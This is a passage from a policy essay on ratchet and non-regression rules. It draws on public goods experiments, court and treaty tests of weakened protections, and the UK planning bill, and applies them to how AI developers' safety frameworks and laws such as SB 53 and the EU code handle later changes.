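| Last period | 28.7% | 32.3% | 30.3% |
| Average | 39.8% | 22.3% | 20.3% |
| Total given per group and game | 897 | 635 | 604 |

Contributions rose under the ratchets and fell under free choice, but people under the ratchets started so low that the rise could not make up for it. Experience made them more cautious. Those under the strong ratchet began the first game at 23% and the fifth at under 2%.

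The weak and strong ratchets gave almost the same results. Being unable to go back down apparently put people off, and the added duty to keep increasing made little difference. If that holds elsewhere, a duty of progression discourages initial ambition about as much as plain non-regression does.

A selfish and perfectly rational player would have given 15 every time with or without the weak ratchet, so the theory of hidden ability does not explain these results. Gallier and Sturm point to fear of exploitation. A participant who gives 60 and sees the others give 10 can cut back in the next period under free choice, but under a ratchet must keep giving at least 60 until the game ends. Under a ratchet, people who had given more than their partners in one game cooperated less in the next, by 7 to 9 percentage points after allowing for how much they had given before. Under free choice, the difference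 was less than one point.

A later experiment with 368 participants found a milder effect (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024, *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*). It used a simpler game in which each unit given returned half a unit to every member of the group. The ratchet again lowered contributions in the first round, from 46.4 to 20.9 out of 100, but by the last round people under the ratchet were giving 35.6 and the others 11.1. The averages were 28.7 with the ratchet and 31.5 without it, too close to tell apart. Neither study supports the idea that a ratchet raises total contributions, but they disagree on whether it does much harm.

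Splitting each round into five smaller decisions helped far more. Average contributions nearly doubled, to 59.5 without a ratchet and 58.4 with one. Participants could give a small amount, see whether the others matched it, and then give more. This reduced the risk of being exploited, which matters because people react more strongly to being exploited than to exploiting others. In the basic game without a ratchet, participants who had given more than their partners cut their next contribution by 17.2, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2.

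In some earlier experiments, people did give more when they could only raise their pledges than when they could also lower them. Gallier and Sturm describe these studies, by Dorsey and by Kurzban and colleagues. Participants could watch one another's pledges and revise their own continuously during a period, so they could raise them in tiny steps as others did the same. A pledge also bound them only until the end of the period, so a generous one did not commit them to anything in later periods.

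### A common minimum

If people hold back because they fear being exploited, a guarantee that others will also contribute should help. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) tested such a guarantee in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*. They used data from 464 participants, about half of them from the original experiment by Gallier and Sturm. Before each game, every member of a group proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone. Nobody could be forced to give more than they had proposed, and a high proposal was safe because it became the minimum only if everyone else proposed at least as much. The weak ratchet then applied as before.

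With a binding minimum, cooperation averaged 49.3%, about twice the 24.5% under the ratchet alone. It was also about 11 points higher than under free choice, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. A recommended minimum did not raise cooperation significantly above the level under the ratchet alone. It seemed to help in the first game, but the benefit faded as people saw others ignore it.

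A binding minimum resembles the mutual promises in trade agreements, except that the computer enforced it perfectly. Even with this advantage, cooperation never exceeded 65% of the best possible level. One cautious member was enough to keep a group's minimum low, and the same could happen if AI developers had to agree unanimously on a common standard.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Companies often base a manager's budget target on last year's results, which could produce the same behaviour as in Soviet factories. This is difficult to show because a good year is often partly luck, so results tend to fall back the next year even if nobody is holding back. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020), a study of senior managers' and executives' incentives, showed that the tests in earlier studies could indicate a ratchet effect where none existed. It proposed a better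 test, but its criticism is a reason to treat older findings about company targets with caution.

Amano and Ohashi's study of Japanese televisions, summarised by Gallier and Sturm, gives a clearer example. Japanese regulations required every television sold in a target year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best one sold in an earlier base year. Manufacturers responded by holding back efficiency so that they could keep selling less efficient models. AI companies could hold back safeguards in the same way if a regulator made the strongest safeguard on any AI model the minimum for all of them. Gallier and Sturm also mention a field study by Macartney that detected ratcheting under school accountability schemes.

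### What weakens the effect

The formula shows how much difference some remedies could make. The figures below use the same 10% discount rate. Unless the table says otherwise, the next target moves by half of any excess or shortfall.

| Arrangement | Share of the bonus that survives |
|---|---|
| Next target depends on the factory's own results | 17% |
| Target moves by a tenth of the excess instead of half | 50% |
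| Manager has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year | 48% |
| Shared target depends on the average of four factories | 79% |
| Shared target depends on the average of ten factories | 92% |
| Planner promises not to raise the target, and managers believe it | 100% |

Turnover makes managers less likely to hold back, because a manager who leaves won't have to meet the higher targets. But it is a doubtful remedy, since that manager also won't have to deal with the consequences of neglecting repairs or training.

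Setting a factory's target by comparing it with others works better, because its own success barely affects the target. But the comparison has to include enough factories. If only four share a target, each still has some influence on it, and their managers can more easily agree to hold back. The Japanese rule also compared firms, but it used the best product instead of an average. A firm that sold an outstanding television could therefore raise the standard for its whole range.

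If the planner credibly promises not to raise the target, managers no longer have this reason to hold back. But if the original target turns out to be far too easy, the planner has to keep paying bonuses for ordinary work. Managers know that the planner will be tempted to break the promise in exactly those cases.

### Floors under performance and floors under promises

A one-way rule can apply to what a company does or to what it has promised, and the incentives differ. A ratchet clause sets a minimum for what the company does, so the calculation about permanent targets applies directly. An AI company that has promised quarterly tests has good reason not to try monthly ones unless it is confident it can keep them up.

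A rule that only stops the company from weakening its promises gives it no reason to test less, because any tests beyond those promised stay voluntary. The rule does give the company a reason to promise less, by leaving monthly testing out of its safety framework. This does less harm than holding back on the testing itself, because the public still benefits from the extra tests.

The requirement to be 90% sure does not apply unchanged to promises, because it depends on the manager earning the bonus only once but being penalized for a shortfall every year. A company that promises more may win customers or public trust for as long as the promise lasts, which would make a permanent commitment easier to accept. If it gets only a day of good publicity, its position is closer to the manager's.

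The theory of hidden ability applies to both kinds of floor whenever someone else can set the next requirement. A regulator that sees a company comfortably running monthly tests may decide to make them compulsory, even if the one-way rule covers only written promises. To avoid this, the company might test less often or keep quiet about its tests. The regulator could announce that voluntary testing will not affect future requirements, but its successor may not feel bound by that.

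The group experiments most closely resemble a rule that sets a floor under performance. Every contribution was an actual payment that also set the next minimum, so nobody could give more without accepting a higher floor. The experiments show how reluctant people are to lock in a costly action while others remain free to do less, and this concern seems just as relevant to a written pause commitment. But they cannot show how far people would lower their promises if they were free to do more than they promised, as AI companies usually are. The participants were also playing for only about €10 each, and had no customers, regulators or reputation to think about.

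## What counts as weakening: comparing rules or comparing results

A one-way rule works only if someone can tell when a commitment has become weaker. Courts and treaties differ widely in the baseline they use, how they compare a commitment with it, which excuses for weakening they accept and who decides.

| | Baseline | What reviewers compare | What excuses a reduction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
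| France, ministers' orders | Rules in force before the change | Protection under the old and new rules | Nothing, though the ministry may show that protection has not fallen | Conseil d'État |
| France, pesticide laws | Existing guarantees of a constitutional right | Scope and duration of the exemptions | A general interest, if the law is proportionate | Constitutional Council |
| Belgium | Protection under existing legislation | Likely effects of the old and new laws | A reasonable justification, backed by evidence | Constitutional Court |
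| Brazil, council resolutions | The old resolution | What the old and new rules cover | A reasonable replacement | Supreme Court |
| Social rights treaties | Rights people already have | Laws, and sometimes living conditions | Good reasons and a proper study of effects and alternatives | UN and European committees |
| Paris Agreement | The country's current pledge | The old and new pledges | None stated | Each government |
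| EU–UK trade agreement | Protection on 31 December 2020 | Laws and their enforcement | No effect on trade or investment | Panel of experts |
| CAFTA-DR | The country's own labour laws | Whether it enforces them | No effect on trade, or no recurring failure | Arbitrators |
| Ratchet clauses | The law just before the amendment | The old and new laws | None, for listed laws | Arbitrators |
| WTO tariff ceilings | A fixed maximum | The tariff a country charges | Exceptions in WTO rules | WTO panels |

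Ratchet and non-regression rules differ most in what they compare. Under a ratchet clause, a lawyer can usually spot a breach by comparing the old and new laws. In the Greek pensions case, by contrast, the European Committee of Social Rights accepted several of the cuts individually but objected to their combined effect on pensioners.

### The two tests

Under a measure-level test, the reviewer checks each old safeguard separately. A change counts as weakening if any safeguard is removed, covers less or becomes less demanding, even if others improve. Under an outcome-level test, the reviewer estimates the expected harm under the old and new sets of safeguards, and a change counts as weakening only if expected harm rises.

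A reviewer applying an outcome-level test also has to choose which dangers to assume. The reviewer can test both the old and new safeguards against today's dangers, or compare how well last year's safeguards handled last year's dangers with how well this year's handle this year's. The Belgian court took the first approach when it compared the postponed car ban with the original timetable over the same two years.

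Suppose an AI developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons but misses 2% of them. The developer replaces the filter with identity checks on customers who want to ask about dangerous biology, and says this will cut misuse further. The change fails a measure-level test because the developer has removed the filter.

For the outcome-level test, suppose 100 would-be attackers each try to send 100 harmful requests. The filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each request. The account checks keep out 99 of the attackers, but the one who gets through receives answers to all 100 requests.

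| | Filter only | Account checks only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 200 | 100 |
| Attackers who get at least one answer | About 87 | 1 |
| Answers per successful attacker | About 2 | 100 |

The result of the test depends on which outcome matters, so someone has to decide that first. The account checks halve the number of harmful answers, which seems to support the developer. But a hundred answers might add up to a working method, while two stray ones probably would not. The reviewer should also ask why the developer cannot keep both safeguards, since the attacker who passed the checks would then get only about two answers.

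### Evidence and gaming

A measure-level test needs little evidence. The reviewer reads the old and new commitments and confirms that the filter is still running. The reviewer can check the miss rate by sending 1,000 known harmful requests and seeing whether about 20 get through.

Verifying that the account checks stop 99% of attackers is much harder. The developer can count the customers it rejected, but it does not know how many attackers it accepted. It could hire people to try to open accounts under false identities. If they made 50 attempts and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 failures in a row, and the testers would have to be as resourceful as real attackers.

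Developers can game both tests. If the commitment mentions only "a filter", the developer can loosen the filter's settings until it misses 10% of harmful requests. Including the miss rate in the commitment would prevent this, though the developer might then tune the filter to the test questions. The developer could also promise only "appropriate safeguards", which would let it remove any particular safeguard without breaking the promise.

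Under an outcome-level test, the developer can choose a measure of harm that favors it, count safeguards it has only planned, or exaggerate the risk under its old safeguards. Brazil similarly gained room for more emissions when it recalculated its 2005 baseline. This kind of gaming is probably harder to catch because it happens in the assumptions behind an estimate and the developer holds most of the data.

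### The British duty to make a statement

The United Kingdom has a rule that can be read either way. Section 20 of the Environment Act 2021, in the part headed *Environmental governance*, applies when a minister introduces a bill that he or she thinks contains environmental law. Before the bill's first full debate, the minister must make one of two statements:

- The bill will not reduce the level of protection provided for by any existing environmental law.
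- The minister cannot say this, but the government wants to proceed anyway.

Parliament can still weaken protections, but the government is supposed to say so first. The baseline includes laws that have not yet taken effect, which would have settled the argument over future protections in the Brussels case. The comparison with that baseline is looser, because ministers may consider whether a different provision would protect the environment equally well, and may count unused powers in the bill. A minister could therefore abolish a firm safeguard, take a power to create another, and still state that the bill does not reduce protection.

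Ministers also judge their own bills. They made the first statement about an earlier bill, on levelling up and regeneration. The Office for Environmental Protection (2022), a public watchdog, did not know how they had compared the old and new law, and suggested that they publish their analysis.

### The 2025 planning bill

In March 2025 the housing secretary, Angela Rayner, made the first statement about the Planning and Infrastructure Bill. Under the existing Habitats Regulations, an authority could normally approve a project affecting one of England's most strictly protected wildlife sites only if it was certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that the project would not harm the site's integrity. It could make an exception only if there was an overriding public interest, no alternative existed, and compensation kept the network of sites coherent.

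The bill let developers pay a levy instead. Natural England, the government's nature agency, would spend the money under an Environmental Delivery Plan covering a wider area. The minister could approve a plan if its conservation measures were "likely to be sufficient to outweigh" the damage to each habitat or species it covered.

The government expected this to be better for nature as well as for housing. According to its guide to the bill, the existing rules produced scattered projects that merely maintained the status quo. In some areas that had received advice on nutrient pollution between 2020 and 2022, builders still had no way to offset the pollution. NatureSpace Partnership's *Part 3 of the Planning & Infrastructure Bill* (2025), which quotes the guide, is a barrister's opinion for a company that runs a licensing scheme for great crested newts and might lose business under the new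 system. The barrister considered Rayner's statement incorrect but thought no court could review it.

The Office for Environmental Protection's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), a letter of advice sent to Rayner in May, also called the bill a regression. The office welcomed the aim of better results overall, but said this was different from keeping strong legal protection for particular habitats and species. It objected that "likely" was far less certain than the existing standard, and that ministers would assume every conservation measure would go ahead even if the evidence suggested otherwise. In an extreme case, a developer could destroy a protected site entirely in exchange for improvements elsewhere.

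When asked in Parliament about this advice and why the government had made the first statement, Taylor (2025), in *Planning*, replied for the housing ministry that the new system would not reduce "overall levels of environmental protection". The word "overall" does not appear in section 20, which refers to the protection provided by "any existing environmental law". Adding it turns a comparison of particular laws into a comparison of totals. The Act does let ministers count different provisions that protect equally well, but the government would still have to show that the new system's provisions would do so.

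In July 2025 the government proposed amendments, which its *Summary* (2025) describes. They dealt with several of the watchdog's objections:

| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Measures are "likely" to outweigh the damage | Measures "will materially outweigh" the damage |
| Timing | No schedule required | Plans must set out the order of conservation work in relation to building |
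| Improvements at other sites | Allowed if Natural England thinks them appropriate | Allowed only if they help the habitat or species more than local measures would |
| Poor results | Back-up measures are optional | Plans must include back-up measures, and Natural England must use them if the main ones fail |

In *Nature Restoration Fund*, the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook (2025), told the watchdog that the package of amendments substantively addressed its advice. The watchdog agreed in its reply, *Planning and Infrastructure Bill – amendments* (2025), that the amendments substantially allayed its concerns. It still thought the bill would lower protection in some respects "on the face of the law", but it thought a good result for nature and the economy was more likely "in the round". In effect, the bill failed a measure-level test, which compares rules, but had a reasonable chance of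 passing an outcome-level test, which compares results.

The bill became law in December 2025. Natural England (2025) promised reports at the middle and end of each plan on whether it was on track. If a plan falls short, the minister must take proportionate remedial action but may consider the cost, so some of the damage may remain.

Natural England published the first draft plan, for Norfolk, in September 2026. According to the environment department's press release, Defra's *Government unveils plans to unlock over 15,000 new homes* (2026), the plan would support up to 15,780 homes and more than offset their impact on nature. The Office for Environmental Protection's *OEP welcomes the intent of EDP but raises concerns* (2026) found that the draft did not yet demonstrate this. The draft relied mainly on compensation instead of cutting pollution at its source, and some measures might not be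 fully working by the plan's end date. It also did not specify when back-up measures would start or explain how the work went beyond existing legal requirements.

But the stricter rules had not produced good results either. The watchdog said the Norfolk sites were severely degraded and still deteriorating, and that the area of protected sites in good condition had shrunk over two decades. Development is only one source of the pollution, so a rule that stops builders from adding to it cannot restore a river on its own.

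The French wetlands ruling suggests how to combine the two tests. Removing a safeguard would count as a weakening unless the company proved that the replacement protected people equally well. In the invented AI example, the developer could run the filter and the account checks together for a few months. The filter's records would show how many harmful requests still came from approved customers, evidence the developer lacks. The filter would also still be in place if the account checks worked poorly.

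### When a rule turns out to be useless

A strict measure-level test would force a company to keep a safeguard that does nothing. Mitchell and Munro warn that strict treaty clauses expose governments to liability even for legitimate and reasonable changes to their environmental laws. The Hungarian test avoids this problem, at least in principle. Sulyok explains that the Constitutional Court first compares the old and new guarantees, and examines the government's reasons only if protection has become weaker. Simplifying procedures does not justify a real reduction in protection, but a government should not need to justify dropping a useless rule.

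The company would still have to show that the safeguard was useless. If a filter blocks none of 300 realistic attacks, it probably stops fewer than 1% of such attacks, and removing it would add little risk. But if the filter failed only because the company had stopped updating it, the company should repair it, since otherwise any developer could escape a commitment by neglecting it. If the filter could never have worked, the danger it was meant to address remains. Brazil's Supreme Court accepted that the rule on reservoirs needed changing but would not let the council leave a gap in regulation.

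### Gains in one area and losses in another

Suppose a developer moves staff from cybersecurity to biological safeguards. The yearly chance of a serious cyberattack using its model rises from 4% to 6%, while the chance of a biological attack falls from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a cyberattack would kill 100 people and a biological attack 100,000, expected deaths per year rise from 4 to 6 for cyberattacks and fall from 300 to 200 for biological attacks.

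The exchange appears to save 98 lives a year on average. But by the same reasoning, the developer could let the chance of a cyberattack rise to 100%, because the extra 96 expected deaths would still be fewer than the 100 it had prevented. The case would depend entirely on a drop of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a very rare event, and nobody can measure such a small drop reliably. Different people may also bear the two risks.

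The British planning law limits this kind of exchange. A plan must produce an improvement for each habitat or species it covers, so a gain for one cannot make up for a loss to another. The plan can, however, offset harm to a habitat in one place by improving the same habitat elsewhere. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to maintain protection separately against biological, cyber and other dangers, while letting it replace one safeguard with another within each area. This would prevent some worthwhile exchanges, but a developer could ask an outside reviewer to permit one.

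### The same rule and a growing danger

A safeguard can stay the same while the protection it gives falls. Expected harm depends on how many harmful requests people send, what share of them the filter misses, and how likely each answer is to lead to an attack. If the filter keeps missing 2%, but the number of harmful requests triples and a new model makes each answer five times as likely to lead to an attack, expected harm rises fifteenfold.

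| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests a month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share the filter misses | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful answers a month | 200 | 600 |
| Chance that an answer leads to an attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected attacks a month | 0.0002 | 0.003 |

Expected harm is 15 times higher, even though the developer has kept its promise exactly as written. To keep expected harm constant, the developer would have to cut the miss rate to about 0.13%. The miss rate would probably rise instead, because attackers share methods that work.

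A measure-level test cannot detect this problem. An outcome-level test that applies the old and new safeguards to the same dangers cannot detect it either, because the safeguards are identical. The reviewer has to compare expected harm over time.

Blaming a company for every increase in risk would be unfair. If a rival leaks a dangerous recipe and more people try to use it, the company has not weakened anything. But a developer chooses when to release a more capable model, so it can reasonably be expected to strengthen its safeguards first. Capability thresholds partly serve this purpose, though a model can become considerably more dangerous between two thresholds without triggering any new requirement.

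## What AI safety frameworks and laws say about later changes

As of December 2026, no major AI developer appears to have a general duty not to weaken its safety framework. California and the European Union expect developers to publish changes and explain them, and the companies mostly promise the same or less in their own policies. Anthropic makes one narrow promise to keep particular protections, and the EU's code of practice comes fairly close to requiring improvement.

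### How Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto over them. The policy commits the company to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and recording the differences in a changelog. Anthropic could therefore publish a weaker policy and start applying it the same day.

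Anthropic does not promise to give reasons for changes, though it usually does so in its changelog. In the entry for version 3.4, for example, it explains why fewer employees now receive unredacted risk reports. It also keeps a public page of past versions, some with a redline (a marked-up comparison with the previous text) (Anthropic, 2026). The page has redlines for four fairly small updates but not for version 3.0, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic explained its reasoning for that version separately, but readers have to find the individual changes themselves.

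The policy comes closest to barring weaker safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Suppose the first version stopped 95% of attacks and the current one stops 99%. If the first version is the baseline, Anthropic could go back to 95%. But its broader promise of "equally or more robust measures over time" could mean that each improvement raises the baseline. A footnote describes this part of the policy as a summary of commitments from elsewhere, so it may not be a separate promise.

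A looser rule covers Anthropic's other safeguards. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that describes the protections on its models. It promises either to keep its practices in line with that description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It also says it should make a "strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, which is a mild test based on outcomes. The rule applies to Anthropic's practices as well as its written policy. If the company stopped running an important test without changing its policy, it would have to say so, though perhaps not for several months.

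### Goals that are supposed to rise

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. When it meets a goal, it sets a new one, which is a loose form of progression. For example, by April 2026 it had launched ambitious security research projects, so it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a Roadmap goal simply because it could not reach it. It may still lower a goal for other reasons, such as a new view of how best to reduce a risk, and a team that has missed a target can often find such a reason. Anthropic also says the goals are not hard commitments. But it keeps old Roadmaps online and has to discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, so outsiders can see whether a goal became easier just after the company missed it.

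### Matching safer rivals

If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar or lower cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match or exceed the result. It does not promise to delay its models in the meantime.

Anthropic makes a stronger promise about models that can automate AI research. If all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay its own models until it can. The promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

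These clauses resemble the Japanese television rule, which led manufacturers to hold back efficiency improvements. AI developers have less reason to hold back safeguards, because a developer that improves its safeguards raises Anthropic's standard and not its own. A bigger problem is that Anthropic has to know what its rivals are doing. Developers keep some safeguards secret so that attackers cannot study them, and Anthropic, which judges the evidence itself, admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies.

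### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI can change its Preparedness Framework more easily. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews proposed changes and advises on them, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's board has to approve a change first.

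OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year. The framework's rules on updates do not commit OpenAI to publishing its reasons for changes, although the 2025 version came with a list of changes that explained many of them.

In that version, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This did not break a promise, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework in time.

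OpenAI tightened its practices before it finished the new text. It required stronger isolation for risky research and expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being checked. If a one-way rule prevented OpenAI from weakening its written commitments, the computing power required would give it a reason to leave the monitoring out of its frameworks.

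The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has firmer rules about changes. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its justification for them within 30 days. It presents these changes to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under California law and uses it as the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

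### Lowering safeguards because of a careless rival

OpenAI's escape clause lets it relax its requirements for a type of capability when a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, on several conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
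- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

These conditions provide some protection, but they restrain OpenAI least when the rival is most careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attackers and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop 80%. OpenAI's safeguards would still have to stop more than 80%. If the rival's model had no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective. OpenAI could also argue that loosening its safeguards would hardly affect the total risk, because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. This argument would fail if OpenAI's model were much more capable, because attackers would then gain something they could not get elsewhere.

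Unlike France's 2026 pesticide exemptions, OpenAI's clause has no time limit and no outside check on whether it is needed. OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the clause does not require it to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would "first" confirm the facts and acknowledge the adjustment, which suggests that the public would hear before the change, but the framework itself sets no date for the acknowledgment.

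OpenAI might not need the clause to relax its safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. A careless rival could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without publicly acknowledging the change.

Anthropic handles the same problem through its approval process. It may justify going ahead with a risky model partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which gives the trust a veto that it lacks over changes to the policy itself. The report must also compare the company's safeguards with its competitors'.

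### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework, 3.1, in April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety* page lists all four versions since May 2024, so anyone can compare them. The company says it will keep developing the framework as it identifies new risks. This statement does not commit the company to keeping the old safeguards, although new risks would normally call for more.

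In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This was broader than OpenAI's clause, which applied only if a rival released something dangerous first.

METR compared the policies of twelve developers in 2025, including Meta and Amazon, and all twelve policies allowed for updates. Amazon promised in its February 2025 framework to review it at least once a year and update it as necessary to keep its protocols robust, though Amazon decides what counts as robust.

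### The public rules

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies acknowledged that their approach might evolve and agreed to explain any changes publicly. They also agreed to keep investing in better ways to assess and reduce risks. These commitments are voluntary. The later rules are more specific about changes:

| | What a developer must provide | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A public update with reasons | None | None |
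| EU code of practice | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed | Five business days to give the EU's AI Office the new version | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The modified framework and a justification, if the change is material | 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The modified framework and a justification, if the change is material | 30 days | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

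The European penalty could be much larger than the American ones. For a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But signing the code is voluntary, and the fines are for breaching the AI Act, not the code. A company that does not sign, as Meta declined to do in July 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

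SB 53 requires AI companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish a justification, so it could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later.

The EU code also asks companies to keep their frameworks at least "state of the art", and OpenAI repeats this commitment in its governance framework. Of the public rules, this one comes closest to a duty to improve. If researchers found a much better way to detect dangerous abilities, a company that ignored it could fall below the required standard even if its framework stayed the same. The same rule may let a company drop an old safeguard if experts no longer consider it good practice, and experts may disagree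 about that for years.

No federal law adds to these duties. The main bills pending in Congress in early December 2026 would have the government evaluate frontier models and let it block dangerous ones. These powers would apply to models rather than to the wording of frameworks, but developers could gain less from weakening their frameworks, since officials could still stop a release.

### Promises that developers can withdraw

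The provisions fall into four kinds:

| | Disclosure of changes | Reasons for changes | Bar on weakening | Duty to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Not promised | Chemical and biological protections only | New goals, and some matching of rivals |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Promised for adjustments to a careless rival | Not promised | Safeguards must stay above the careless rival's | An expectation only |
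| OpenAI's governance framework | Material changes | Yes | None | Keep it state of the art |
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Yes | None | Keep investing in better methods |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | None | Keep it state of the art |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Material changes | Yes | None | None |

None of the frameworks or laws in the table contains a general ban on weakening commitments or a duty to strengthen them over time, like the Paris Agreement's. Anthropic's board could remove even the company's promise about chemical and biological protections through the ordinary procedure for changing the policy.

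SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, but not to rewrite it. If a company stopped running an expensive test that its framework required, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. But the company would meet the law's requirements on changes if it deleted the test from the framework before stopping it and published a justification on time.

The law also sets no standard for a good justification. A Californian developer could write that a test had become too slow or that its competitors did not run it, and no official would have to ask for evidence, whereas Belgium's Constitutional Court did ask for it in the Brussels case. A knowingly false explanation might still violate SB 53, which also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

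These duties apply to the document that a company files under the law, which need not contain its most ambitious promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their legal documents close to the minimum and make bolder promises elsewhere. If lawmakers amended SB 53 only to forbid companies from weakening their commitments, the rule would probably not cover those bolder promises.

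## Testing the revisions made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened some of their written safety commitments since 2024 and strengthened others. Most of the weakened commitments would fail a strict rule like the one French courts apply to ministers, though some might pass a softer rule like Belgium's. The main dispute is about promises to pause. A reviewer who counts only the safeguards already in use will find little lost, but one who also counts promises about future models will find a large retreat.

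### The four steps

The legal cases suggest four questions about any revision:

1. What protection did the company provide or promise just before the change?
2. Did the change reduce it?
3. Did the company have a good reason, with evidence to support it?
4. Did it add something that protects people equally well?

The baseline in the first question can include only safeguards in operation (narrow) or also written promises that have not yet taken effect (broad). Belgium's Council of State used a broad baseline when it counted the later stages of the Brussels car ban. The results below use the broad baseline unless otherwise noted.

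For the second question, a likely loss is enough, since the French judges did not require proof that a wetland had been damaged. The third question follows the Belgian court, which checked the parliament's evidence and asked whether a more limited change would have worked. The fourth comes from the French wetlands ruling and requires a replacement to have the same scope as the old safeguard. A company cannot count something it was already doing when it made the promise.

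Under a strict rule, a change passes only if it does not reduce protection or the company has added an equivalent safeguard. A softer rule also allows a real loss of protection if the reason is good enough and the change goes no further than necessary.

### Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of testing from three months to six. It had finished the latest round three days late, and said that the extra days had allowed better work and that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, so test quality was evidently a real problem.

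The longer interval still leaves more time for a dangerous ability to go undetected. If the ability appears at a random time, perfect quarterly tests will find it after a month and a half on average, and perfect half-yearly tests after three months. If each quarterly test has an independent one-in-three chance of missing the ability, the average delay for quarterly tests also rises to three months. The change therefore shortens the average delay only if the rushed tests would have missed the ability more than a third of the time, and Anthropic gave no figure for how often they would. Anthropic's reason supports a smaller change than the one it made, because a grace period of two or three weeks would have covered a three-day delay.

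The same revision widened Anthropic's escape clause, as Williams and Freund describe. The original let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This advocacy might help eventually, but it would not replace the lowered safeguards in the meantime.

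Anthropic also conceded that its methods could not reliably establish the sixfold safety buffer for model growth that its first policy had called for, and changed the policy to note this. This change is easier to defend because nobody loses much when a company stops promising a measurement it cannot make, although the uncertainty that the buffer was meant to cover remains.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, mostly tightened the policy. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into two levels and committed Anthropic to re-examining its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

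In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, a set of measures to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer who steals the weights for money, or a less skilled employee whom a foreign government has blackmailed.

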